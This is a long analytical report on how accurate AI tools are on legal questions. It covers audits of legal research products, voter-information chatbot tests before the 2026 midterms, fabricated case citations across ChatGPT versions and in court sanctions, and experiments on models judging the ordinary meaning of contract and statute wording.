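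The lawyers came from a single US firm and had experience of legal research. They had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. Neither they nor the products received any context beyond the question, and the lawyers could not ask follow-up questions, as they normally would to find out what a client needs. These limits make the comparison even, but they exclude part of the work that clients pay lawyers to do.

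The lawyers also lost marks for brevity. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer based on the statute and one case, and scored 18%. The products set out the exceptions at length and scored between 80% and 100%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers received fewer zeros overall than the products. A zero meant that a response was substantively wrong or missing, so someone who mainly fears a badly wrong answer might prefer the lawyers despite their lower average. However, some of the products' zeros came from technical failures, which users would not mistake for advice.

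The lawyers still led on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributes this to context, judgement and work across several jurisdictions. In one example, a client asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an "unlicensed broker" in California. The lawyers recognised these as finance terms, cited the securities statute and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered about real estate. This kind of error is hard for a lay user to spot, because the answer may be accurate about a different area of law.

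Vals AI adds that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by 9 points where they did better. Those figures would put the products about 21 points ahead on average, which is inconsistent with the lead of 5 to 9 points in the overall scores. The overall scores are safer to quote.

Participation was voluntary, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication. Some vendors had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals study but opted out when it became a separate study. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters was among the final participants. Companies that expect a poor result have reason to stay out, so the remaining products are probably better than average. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participating vendors are its customers.

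### Why the two studies can both be right

Legal products probably improved between 2024 and 2025, but these two studies can't show it by comparing a 33% error rate in 2024 with 80% accuracy in 2025.

| | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of testing | March to May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Legal products | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage |
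| Questions | Deliberately difficult | Typical of private practice, with a note on which body of law to search |
| Right conclusion, small factual error | Hallucination | 2 points out of 3 for accuracy |
| Right as far as it goes, but leaves something out | Correct | Loses points unless the omission is minor |
| Who chose the products | The researchers | The vendors, who could also withdraw |

The same answers can get very different results depending on how they are scored. The "80%" in the Vals study is the share of available points earned, not the share of answers that were right. For example, if five of ten hypothetical answers earn the full 3 points for accuracy, four earn 2 and one earns 1, they total 24 points out of 30, or 80%. If each of the five imperfect answers contained a factual error, Magesh and colleagues would have recorded a hallucination rate of 50%. If the five had only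 left things out, the rate could have been zero.

The more useful measure depends on the reader. A lawyer who will rework the answer can tolerate small errors and wants to know whether the substance is sound, which is close to what Vals AI measured. Someone who plans to copy a sentence into a court filing needs every statement in it to be true.

The note on where to search also matters. When told "Search California primary law to answer this question", a product doesn't have to work out which jurisdiction's law applies, and a tenant or small trader would rarely know to add such a note. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by 14 points on average, though ChatGPT's score did not fall.

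### Voting rules as a test of place and date

Election law poses the same difficulty for ordinary people, because registration deadlines and ballot procedures differ between states and sometimes between counties, and change from one election to the next. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that an answer for the wrong year or state can make a voter miss a deadline. Anyone can use the chatbots and these questions have official answers, so auditors can check the chatbots' answers without a vendor's permission. Several did so before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

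De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June with web search on. They asked 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the responses with answers compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete, about 12% were outdated or false, and 16% were incomplete. GPT-5.5 did best at 89%, and four of the six models scored between 61% and 66%. Two responses from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

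The researchers treat 12% as the share of responses that could seriously mislead a voter, which may be too low. Their grading guide defines an incomplete response as one that is correct at its core but omits a required step, which could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. For someone who relies on the answer alone, 29% is the more relevant figure.

Asking in Spanish lowered the share of good responses from 71% to 55%, mostly because more responses left out exceptions or details. Neither the number nor the type of sources a model cited was clearly related to accuracy.

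De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent legal changes or disputes, so their rates are probably higher than a national average. They also asked each model each question only once, and a second attempt might have produced a different answer.

The consultancy Dewey Square Group later tested seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to the summary of that story in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going on the wrong day. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot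 and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could register too late.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of the testing used an API, the connection for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is a serious objection to any audit that claims to test what the public sees, because a company can add instructions and filters to its website that developers do not get. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar, but outsiders have not seen that comparison, so it is hard to weigh.

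The June audit also found Claude, at 64%, well behind ChatGPT, but it adds only a little support because it too reached Claude through an API. GPT-5.5 came first in that audit and was reached the same way, so API access doesn't produce poor answers by itself, though it might handicap one company's model more than another's. The safest conclusion is that chatbots differed a great deal on the same kind of question, and that the exact rate for Claude's public website is uncertain.

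These figures can depend more on how failure is defined than on which chatbot is tested. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

This uncertainty matters little to a voter, who can check the deadline on a state election website in a minute or two. That check is worthwhile at any of these error rates, but many legal questions have no comparable page to consult.

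### Why nobody publishes the error rate a user needs

A lawyer choosing a research tool would like to know how often it errs on, say, employment questions in Ohio. Guha and colleagues argue that such figures hardly exist, and that the reason lies in who would have to produce them. (Daniel Ho and Christopher Manning worked on both this paper and the 2024 audit, so they are partly explaining the obstacles they met.)

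Vendors have the money and access to test their products, but they also want to sell them, and they can choose questions that make them look good. Paxton AI announced accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford hallucination benchmark. The task was to recognise when one case explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that programs that only count words get nearly every answer right. Even an honest vendor may not know what to test, because confidentiality can prevent it from seeing what its clients ask.

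Law firms know what questions they ask in practice, but they compete with one another, so a firm that learns which tool works has reason to keep its results private. Paul Weiss, for instance, evaluated a product called Harvey and published no figures. Universities have less reason to keep results private, but they often can't get access to the products, and they earn little academic credit for repeating an old test on a new version. If they publish their questions, developers can train on them. Government bodies have a public mandate but mostly lack the technical staff to run audits.

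Testing language models on legal questions is also expensive. Experts have to grade long answers by hand, and the right answer to a question about eviction, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, can depend on the county and the year.

Competition can push vendors to publish their error rates only if buyers can tell a demanding test from an easy one. Such buyers would become suspicious of vendors that stay silent after a good vendor publishes its rate. Guha and colleagues think that few purchasers of legal software can make this distinction, and the pattern of existing audits supports them. Public chatbots received several independent tests in a single election year, while the two main studies of legal products depended on a vendor relenting and on vendors volunteering.

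In *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Ho and Guha suggest that audits could follow the example of NIST, the US standards agency, which already tests face-recognition software from many companies. If money is short, they would focus on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people without lawyers are most likely to turn to ordinary chatbots.

Until someone does this, a lawyer can run a small private audit using questions from matters already researched. Identifying a bad product this way takes fewer questions than confirming a good one. If a tool answers 30 such questions without a mistake, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 10%. A person without legal training can't run even this small audit, because grading the answers requires the knowledge they were seeking from the chatbot.

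## False citations in experiments and court records

Outsiders can measure the error rate of case citations in legal answers without a vendor's help. Anyone can check whether a case appears in the law reports at the given volume and page, and two people who check will nearly always agree. Researchers have used this method to compare successive versions of ChatGPT, and court records document false citations that lawyers and litigants have filed.

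### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each version was once the default for free users of the website, so people without a lawyer were likely to use it. The Princeton team derived the prompts from real court filings that contained AI-generated false citations, choosing prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay the court's fees. It lists her reasons and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

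The resulting documents contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.001).

These rates are lower bounds because the team counted a citation as false only if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. A real case counted as correct even when it was cited for something the court never decided.

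Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web while drafting. They describe search tools only for a separate program they built to check citations. If the models worked from memory, 6.57% may overstate the error rate for chatbots that look cases up first. If the models could search, the figure is more worrying, because GPT-5.1 made these errors even though it could have looked the cases up.

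The prompts may also be harder than average, since they came from filings that had already gone wrong. The experiment has no human baseline. In briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, the same project found more than ten citation slips, such as volume 216 for volume 276. The experiment's rule would have counted the wrong volume number as false too.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. An obscure case may fit the client's facts better, but it takes longer to verify, and a model is more likely to recall it incorrectly. Obscurity can't fully explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate, though, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and made the fewest errors.

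Eight models from one company are weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. That conclusion rests on a rise after one very good year, and the error rate for GPT-5.1 is still about a quarter of the rate for GPT-3.5. The experiment does show that newer models are not always safer, so a user can't assume that last year's error rate has fallen.

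*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested some models newer than GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025, on a related task. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cited another case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model had to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir took the right holding off the list, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly 88% of the time on the ordinary version of the test.

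Those percentages are not comparable with the Princeton rates because the models were mostly small and cheap, they ran on low reasoning settings, and the substitute holdings resembled the real ones. But the result suggests how a real case comes to be cited for a claim it doesn't support. When no available source supports a point, a model often cites the closest one.

### Five ways for a citation to be false

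A US case citation contains several details. For example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) refers to a case that begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, with the relevant passage on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year. Any of these details can be wrong, and so can the sentence the citation is meant to support. Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five kinds.

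| Kind | Example | What it takes to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A litigant in Nevada cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974). No such case exists | Searching for the case |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Looking up the number and comparing the names |
| Wrong page | A brief gives page 511 for a passage on page 514 | Opening the case at that page |
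| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence on courts' power to police themselves. The decision does not contain it | Searching the opinion for the exact words |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a person suing for defamation must show. The decision says nothing about it | Reading the opinion |

(The wrong-page example is artificial. Liu and colleagues made it by altering a genuine brief, and the real filing they cite under that heading gave no page number at all.)

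The five kinds of error differ greatly in the harm they do. A wrong page number wastes a few minutes of the reader's time. A misquotation that swaps one word for a synonym may still state the law correctly. A misrepresented case can mislead a judge, or a tenant deciding whether to sue, about what the law is. This kind of error takes the most work to find, and Liu and colleagues think it is the most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

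Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters then listed in a public database (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The true share is probably higher, because checking that the authority exists does not catch this error, so it goes unnoticed more often than an invented citation. In the Colombian test, real laws cited for the wrong thing far outnumbered invented ones.

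### The chance that a brief contains a false citation

Someone who files a brief needs every citation in it to be right, so the rate per citation understates the risk. If each citation has a chance *r* of being false, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one false one is:

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Ten is a realistic number of citations for one document. The experiment had about 8,000 citations across eight models and 92 prompts, which is about eleven per document if each model answered each prompt once.

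| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% | about 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | about 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | about 49% |

A false-citation rate that sounds tolerable for one citation gives a short brief close to a 50% chance of containing at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance is about 74% with twenty citations, so citing more cases raises the risk even when the rate per citation stays the same.

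The 49% figure assumes that citation errors are independent, which is doubtful. A model that has little to go on for one point of law will probably struggle with the other citations on that point, so false citations tend to occur in the same brief. This clustering doesn't change the average number of false citations, but it means fewer briefs contain any. At an error rate of 6.57%, a brief with ten citations contains 0.657 false ones on average. If affected briefs averaged three false citations each, only about 22% of briefs would be affected (0.657 ÷ 3). If each brief's citations were either all sound or all false, the figure would be 6.57%. Liu and colleagues do not report how the errors were distributed, so 49% is best treated as the top of a range.

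Clustering also changes how much a reader can learn from a spot check. If errors are independent and three of the ten citations prove sound, the other seven still have the same 38% chance of including a false one as before the check. In the invented example where 22% of briefs contain exactly three false citations, three sound citations lower the chance that a brief contains any false ones from 22% to about 8%. Finding one false citation in that example would mean that two more are among the other nine. A reader who finds one false citation should therefore check all the rest.

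### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

Made-up citations are older than chatbots, and Liu and colleagues found a court discussing one in 2009. The recent cases began with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when Manhattan judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

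Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether the problem was real. His database had 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves.

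The total can only rise, so it is a poor measure of whether the problem is getting worse. The number of new cases per quarter is a better one, and it fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter has had 117 so far and would end at about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models. The decline seems to conflict with the Princeton team's claim that false citations in filings are growing steadily, but their chart shows a running total.

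Part of the fall may disappear as more cases are added to the database. Of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. Yet the database had held only 690 in mid-December 2025. The last two weeks of December can't explain a gap of 249, so many of the older cases must have been added months late. Courts are slow as well. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes sanctions in Delaware over a brief that the lawyers had filed the previous year. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise over the next year, though perhaps not by enough to reverse the trend.

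A drop in AI use probably doesn't explain the decline. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The decline could be due to better models, more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer think a fake citation is worth writing about, but the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Both sides at once

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* began as a lawyer's dispute with a Mississippi town over fees, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who signed and filed them. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock found that both sides had cited nonexistent cases and removed all four lawyers from the case.

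In *A Pox On Everyone's House*, Embry (2026) reports what the lawyers told her. One of the two drafters had used an AI tool for about six months and said she did not know that it could invent cases. She had filed other fictitious citations in the same court, and she filed more in other courts after the problem came to light in this one. The other drafter was a partner at a firm and had not followed its policy requiring lawyers to verify every citation.

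Several safeguards failed here. Neither drafter looked up the cases she cited, and neither local lawyer checked them before signing. The opposing lawyers had a strong incentive to find the invented cases, but it was the judge or her clerk who found them. The firm's policy achieved little because nobody confirmed that people followed it.

Judges' orders can also contain fabrications. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order in a different Mississippi case, about a state law on diversity programmes, and sent the case to another judge. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the first judge's orders had contained invented parties and quotations and a non-existent case.

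### Real cases from a specialist tool

Many lawyers assume that a product built on a legal database will not give them false citations. Casetext, which first sold the research assistant CoCounsel, said in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts", a claim that LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reprints. Thomson Reuters has since bought Casetext and offers CoCounsel through Westlaw. The Stanford and Yale audit did not test CoCounsel.

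In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a brief that a Kentucky lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. His client, John Farris, was appealing the longer sentence he had received for his leading role in drug trafficking. The file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", was the first clue. The judges then found three quotations that were not in the cited sources or in any other source they could find.

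The brief also misdescribed two precedents. It said the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase like the one Farris received, when the court had upheld it. The court in *United States v. Anthony* did set an increase aside, but over how to count the people involved, which had no bearing on Farris. The brief quoted the *Anthony* court as finding no evidence that the defendant directed anyone, although he had conceded that he did.

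All three citations led to genuine sources, so they would have passed the test in the Princeton experiment. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit rejected that as an excuse, because false quotations and misstated holdings mislead a court whether or not the cases exist. The lawyer had practised for 40 years without a disciplinary finding. He had spent six hours adding to the draft but evidently had not checked it properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him his fee and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

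In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor who had made much the same mistake with a generative AI tool. His brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. Legal experience seems to offer little protection against such errors when the lawyer doesn't read the cited cases.

One brief can't show how often CoCounsel errs. Other lawyers may have used it to draft thousands of sound documents, which courts don't write opinions about. *Farris* shows only that CoCounsel can make the kind of error the audit found in other legal tools.

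### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

A false citation that a model produces for a court filing enters a database only if the filer misses it, an opponent or a judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and a researcher finds the decision. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he tracks court decisions and that the number of fake citations in filings is necessarily larger.

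To calculate an error rate, we would need the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody records. Suppose courts identify 400 bad filings in a quarter. That is 2% of AI-assisted filings if there were 20,000 of them, but 0.02% if there were two million. The filing numbers are invented, and both percentages leave out errors that nobody caught. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but we can't tell from his data.

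Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms. He warns that these figures do not establish who makes more errors. People without lawyers may use chatbots more, or judges may be quicker to suspect them. In some of his entries, AI use is suspected but not proven. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the filers who were caught were mostly using chatbots. That would be true even if specialist tools were no safer, as long as more people used chatbots.

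Science has a measurement closer to the one missing for court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and estimates that at least 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. The audit included papers that nobody had complained about, and it found that checks by preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors. To do the same for court filings, auditors would have to draw filings at random and look up every citation, including those that no judge had questioned. They would also have to read the cited cases, or they would miss briefs like the one in *Farris*.

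## Experiments on disputed wording in contracts and statutes

In the disputes below, the two sides disagree about what the words of a contract or statute mean. For example, an insurance payment may depend on whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping". A reader can't look up the answer in a database, as they could to check whether a cited case exists. In the car-accident case, by contrast, GPT-5 followed the law in every version because it had settled rules to apply.

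US judges often decide such disputes by looking for the *ordinary meaning* of the words, or how ordinary speakers of American English would understand them. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested during one Supreme Court argument that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to find it. Surveys take time and money, so judges mostly rely on dictionaries, hypothetical examples and their own sense of the language, though a few have now tried chatbots.

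### Why a judge asked about landscaping

The best-known experiments are by Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor whose policy covered "landscaping" wanted his insurer to cover a claim over an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Newsom got little help from dictionaries, then asked chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked several models what "physically restrained" means. The court had to decide whether threatening someone with a gun restrains them physically. Newsom described both experiments in concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the court's result but adds his own reasons.

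His main argument was that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so they should be able to predict "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases". In *Snell* he asked other judges only to consider whether models might help, and in *Deleon* he gave models a supporting role alongside dictionaries. The alternatives are also weak, since a judge can pick the dictionary that suits a conclusion, and a judge's intuition reflects only one person's use of language.

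However, a model does not survey the billions of sentences it learned from when someone asks about a word. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) suggest that it more likely imitates what people have written *about* words in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions of language. If so, a chatbot may have partly repeated the kind of source that Newsom had already found unhelpful.

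### One insurance claim in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models give consistent answers about ordinary meaning and whether those answers match people's. They used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which 1,338 American English speakers had said whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 people answering each dispute.

In one, Steve's car insurance covers damage to the car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages his GPS device while it is in the car. The researchers asked 15 models whether policies like Steve's covered the loss, and told them to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed term, here "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways. The table gives shortened versions.

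| Question | Answer that means "covered" |
|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | No |
| Do you agree that "Steve is covered"? | Yes |
| Do you agree that "Steve is not covered"? | No |
| Do you disagree that "Steve is covered"? | No |
| Do you disagree that "Steve is not covered"? | Yes |
| Choose: A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A |
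| Choose: A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B |

The policy and the accident stay the same throughout, so a model with a consistent interpretation of the word should reach the same verdict all nine times. Testing 15 models on 138 disputes gave 2,070 cases, and the verdict was the same all nine times in 9 of them.

That is about what coin flips would produce, since all nine verdicts would agree once in 256 attempts, or about 8 times in 2,070. The models were not answering at random, though. Many had a habit, such as always saying "yes". As the table shows, a model that always answers "yes" or "A" finds Steve covered in five wordings and not covered in the other four. One of the smallest models split its verdicts five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes. The figure of 9 therefore partly measures a bias towards certain answers and trouble with the word "not", as well as uncertainty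 about the meaning of insurance terms.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models. It gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes, compared with about 5 expected from coin flips. The "disagree that he is not covered" wording, which is hard for people too, changed its answers most. After the researchers set aside the four wordings that most often produced an outlying verdict, GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all five remaining wordings in 92 disputes, or two-thirds of them. In the other third, its verdict still changed under wordings as simple as "yes or no" and "no or yes".

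A model's consistency across wordings is little reason on its own to trust its answers. Another very small model gave the same answer to all of the same five wordings in 109 of the 138 disputes, more than GPT-4 did. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, it had answered "covered" in all 138.

### How close the answers came to people's

GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Its responses to the plain yes-or-no question correctly predicted the majority human view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

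A chatbot user would probably not do quite as well. The researchers got 83% by measuring how much more probability the model assigned to "yes" than to "no", then using the human answers to set how large the difference had to be to count as "covered". A user sees only the chatbot's answer and has no survey to adjust it with.

The human majority is also an imperfect standard. With 30 people per dispute, a vote of 16 to 14 could easily go the other way with a different 30, so some of GPT-4's "errors" may be near ties. Other errors went against a clear majority. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ran through the floor. Her insurance policy covered damage from a flow of *water* from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did.

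The wording of the test may explain that answer. The researchers told the models to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably one. They asked the human participants only whether the policy covered the claim, so the participants could also consider that paint isn't water. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about one phrase could be misled in the same way if the case depends on a different one.

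The experiment is a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The strongest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and some of the others were tiny. None could reason at length before answering, and the researchers took each verdict from the first word of the response. They chose these models to test the argument that a vast amount of training text is enough, and the results are good evidence against that argument. But the experiment has no human baseline for how much answers change with the wording, because nobody tested all nine wordings on people.

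Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and others (2026), who gave similar disputes to GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers were relatively stable when the wording changed, but they still did not match people's answers well. Newer models may therefore no longer be as sensitive to wording, but still differ from ordinary speakers. A user can notice when two wordings get different answers, but would have to survey ordinary speakers to discover a consistent mismatch with them.

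Reasoning does not always make models steadier either. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional arguments. The models labelled fewer than 70% of the arguments correctly, and features with no logical bearing on the argument heavily influenced their answers. Some reasoning models did worse than mid-sized models without reasoning.

Judges do not always read a text as ordinary speakers do, so the models' error rate should be compared with theirs. Eric Martínez makes this comparison in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), using disputes about ordinary meaning that US courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of lay people on 78% of them. Martínez concludes that models predict how people understand a text about as well as judges do with dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation, but no better. Purushothama and colleagues accept that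 their own figures are similar, but reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Both points are reasonable, and Martínez's result supports using a model as one more fallible aid, as Newsom proposed in *Deleon*, but not letting it overrule the others.

### Two thousand ways to ask

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi also tested models' consistency in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had a model write 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes, then measured how much other models' judgements varied. He concluded that the judgements depended heavily on the wording, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer.

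The five disputes came from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that models could help courts interpret contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), they reanalysed Choi's figures to calculate how often rewording changed the verdict of one model, GPT-4.1. The verdict changed at most 3% of the time in two disputes, between 2% and 9% in a third, and roughly 30% to 50% in the other two.

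Arbel and Hoffman are defending their own proposal, but the breakdown is useful whether or not one accepts it. In some disputes the wording of the question hardly affects the model's answer, while in others it nearly decides it, and average sensitivity obscures this difference. If a verdict changes when the user rephrases the question, the question may be close. A steady verdict doesn't show that the question is easy, since GPT-5's answers were fairly steady and still differed from people's.

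Choi also asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. The three models' answers were 20 to 24 points from it. Arbel and Hoffman cite this similarity in defence of the models.

For ordinary meaning, though, Roberts wanted to poll 100 people, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. If each person is off by about 22 points, independently of the others, the average of 100 people will typically be off by only about 2. A model that misses by 20 points is about as accurate as one person, while Newsom hoped for something much closer to the poll.

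### A reliability gap and an epistemic gap

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) distinguishes two problems with using language models to interpret legal texts. The *reliability gap* is the lack of consistent results, and the *epistemic gap* is the lack of a reason to think that the method measures the right thing. Even if a model gave the same answer every time, a court would still need a reason to think that the answer measures meaning.

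Their example of an epistemic gap is surveying people who eat breakfast cereal to find the temperature of the sun's surface. Even an enormous, carefully designed and perfectly repeatable survey would measure only what cereal eaters believe.

Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined the examples that supporters of the method had published. They report that small changes to the model, its settings or its input often altered the output enough to change who would win. Brandon Waldon and others similarly got contrary answers by slightly editing Newsom's own questions. They were trying to make the models fail, so their work shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens by accident. In court, both sides have a reason to look for wordings that favor them, and a lawyer could test twenty in private and show the judge only the one that helped.

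A model's results can become more reliable without becoming better evidence of meaning. In earlier work, Arbel and Hoffman measured the probabilities inside a model instead of relying on a single written reply. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that this makes the results more reliable, but ask why those probabilities should count as evidence of meaning. In the GPT-5 follow-up, reliability improved but the results did not match human judgement well, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice.

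Grimmelmann and colleagues also object to treating a persuasive explanation as proof. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude entire case files and judged its opinions good enough for judges to use. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that such experiments show the opposite of what their supporters intend, because they prove that convincing legal prose can be produced without legal reasoning.

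Their strongest claim is that no experiment can show whether these methods give correct results, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning. This claim is too strong for ordinary meaning, at least if ordinary meaning is a fact about how people understand words. Surveys can measure that, and Purushothama and colleagues used one. The claim is more convincing for what two companies intended when they signed a contract, since by the time they are in court, each has an interest in remembering that intent differently.

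### Hiding a clause and asking what it said

Arbel and Hoffman created questions with a right answer by taking real signed contracts, hiding a clause and asking readers to predict what it provided. The readers saw the rest of the contract, a dispute that the clause would decide and four possible outcomes.

The main experiment used three contracts from federal court files, covering a rapper's European tour, a law firm's fees and a supply of bottles to a tea company. It tested 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six leading models from early 2026, with each model run 20 times.

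| Who answered, and what they saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public, with the contract | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, with the contract | 59% |
| Models, with the contract | 88% |
| Models, with only the contract's title | 68% |
| Models, with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models beat the lawyers by a wide margin, and did better without the contract than the lawyers did with it. Their lead may therefore not come from close reading, since a model trained on thousands of fee agreements can guess what another one says without the text. Removing the text did not lower the models' accuracy at all for either the fee agreement or the bottle contract.

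With the tour contract, by contrast, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing without the text, so they had clearly been using it. But the text strongly hinted at the answer. The hidden clause entitled the booking agency to its commission even if the show did not happen, and a sentence elsewhere in the contract said that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Finding that sentence in a long document is useful, and only 32% of the public got the question right, but the task is closer to careful reading than to working out something the contract left unsaid.

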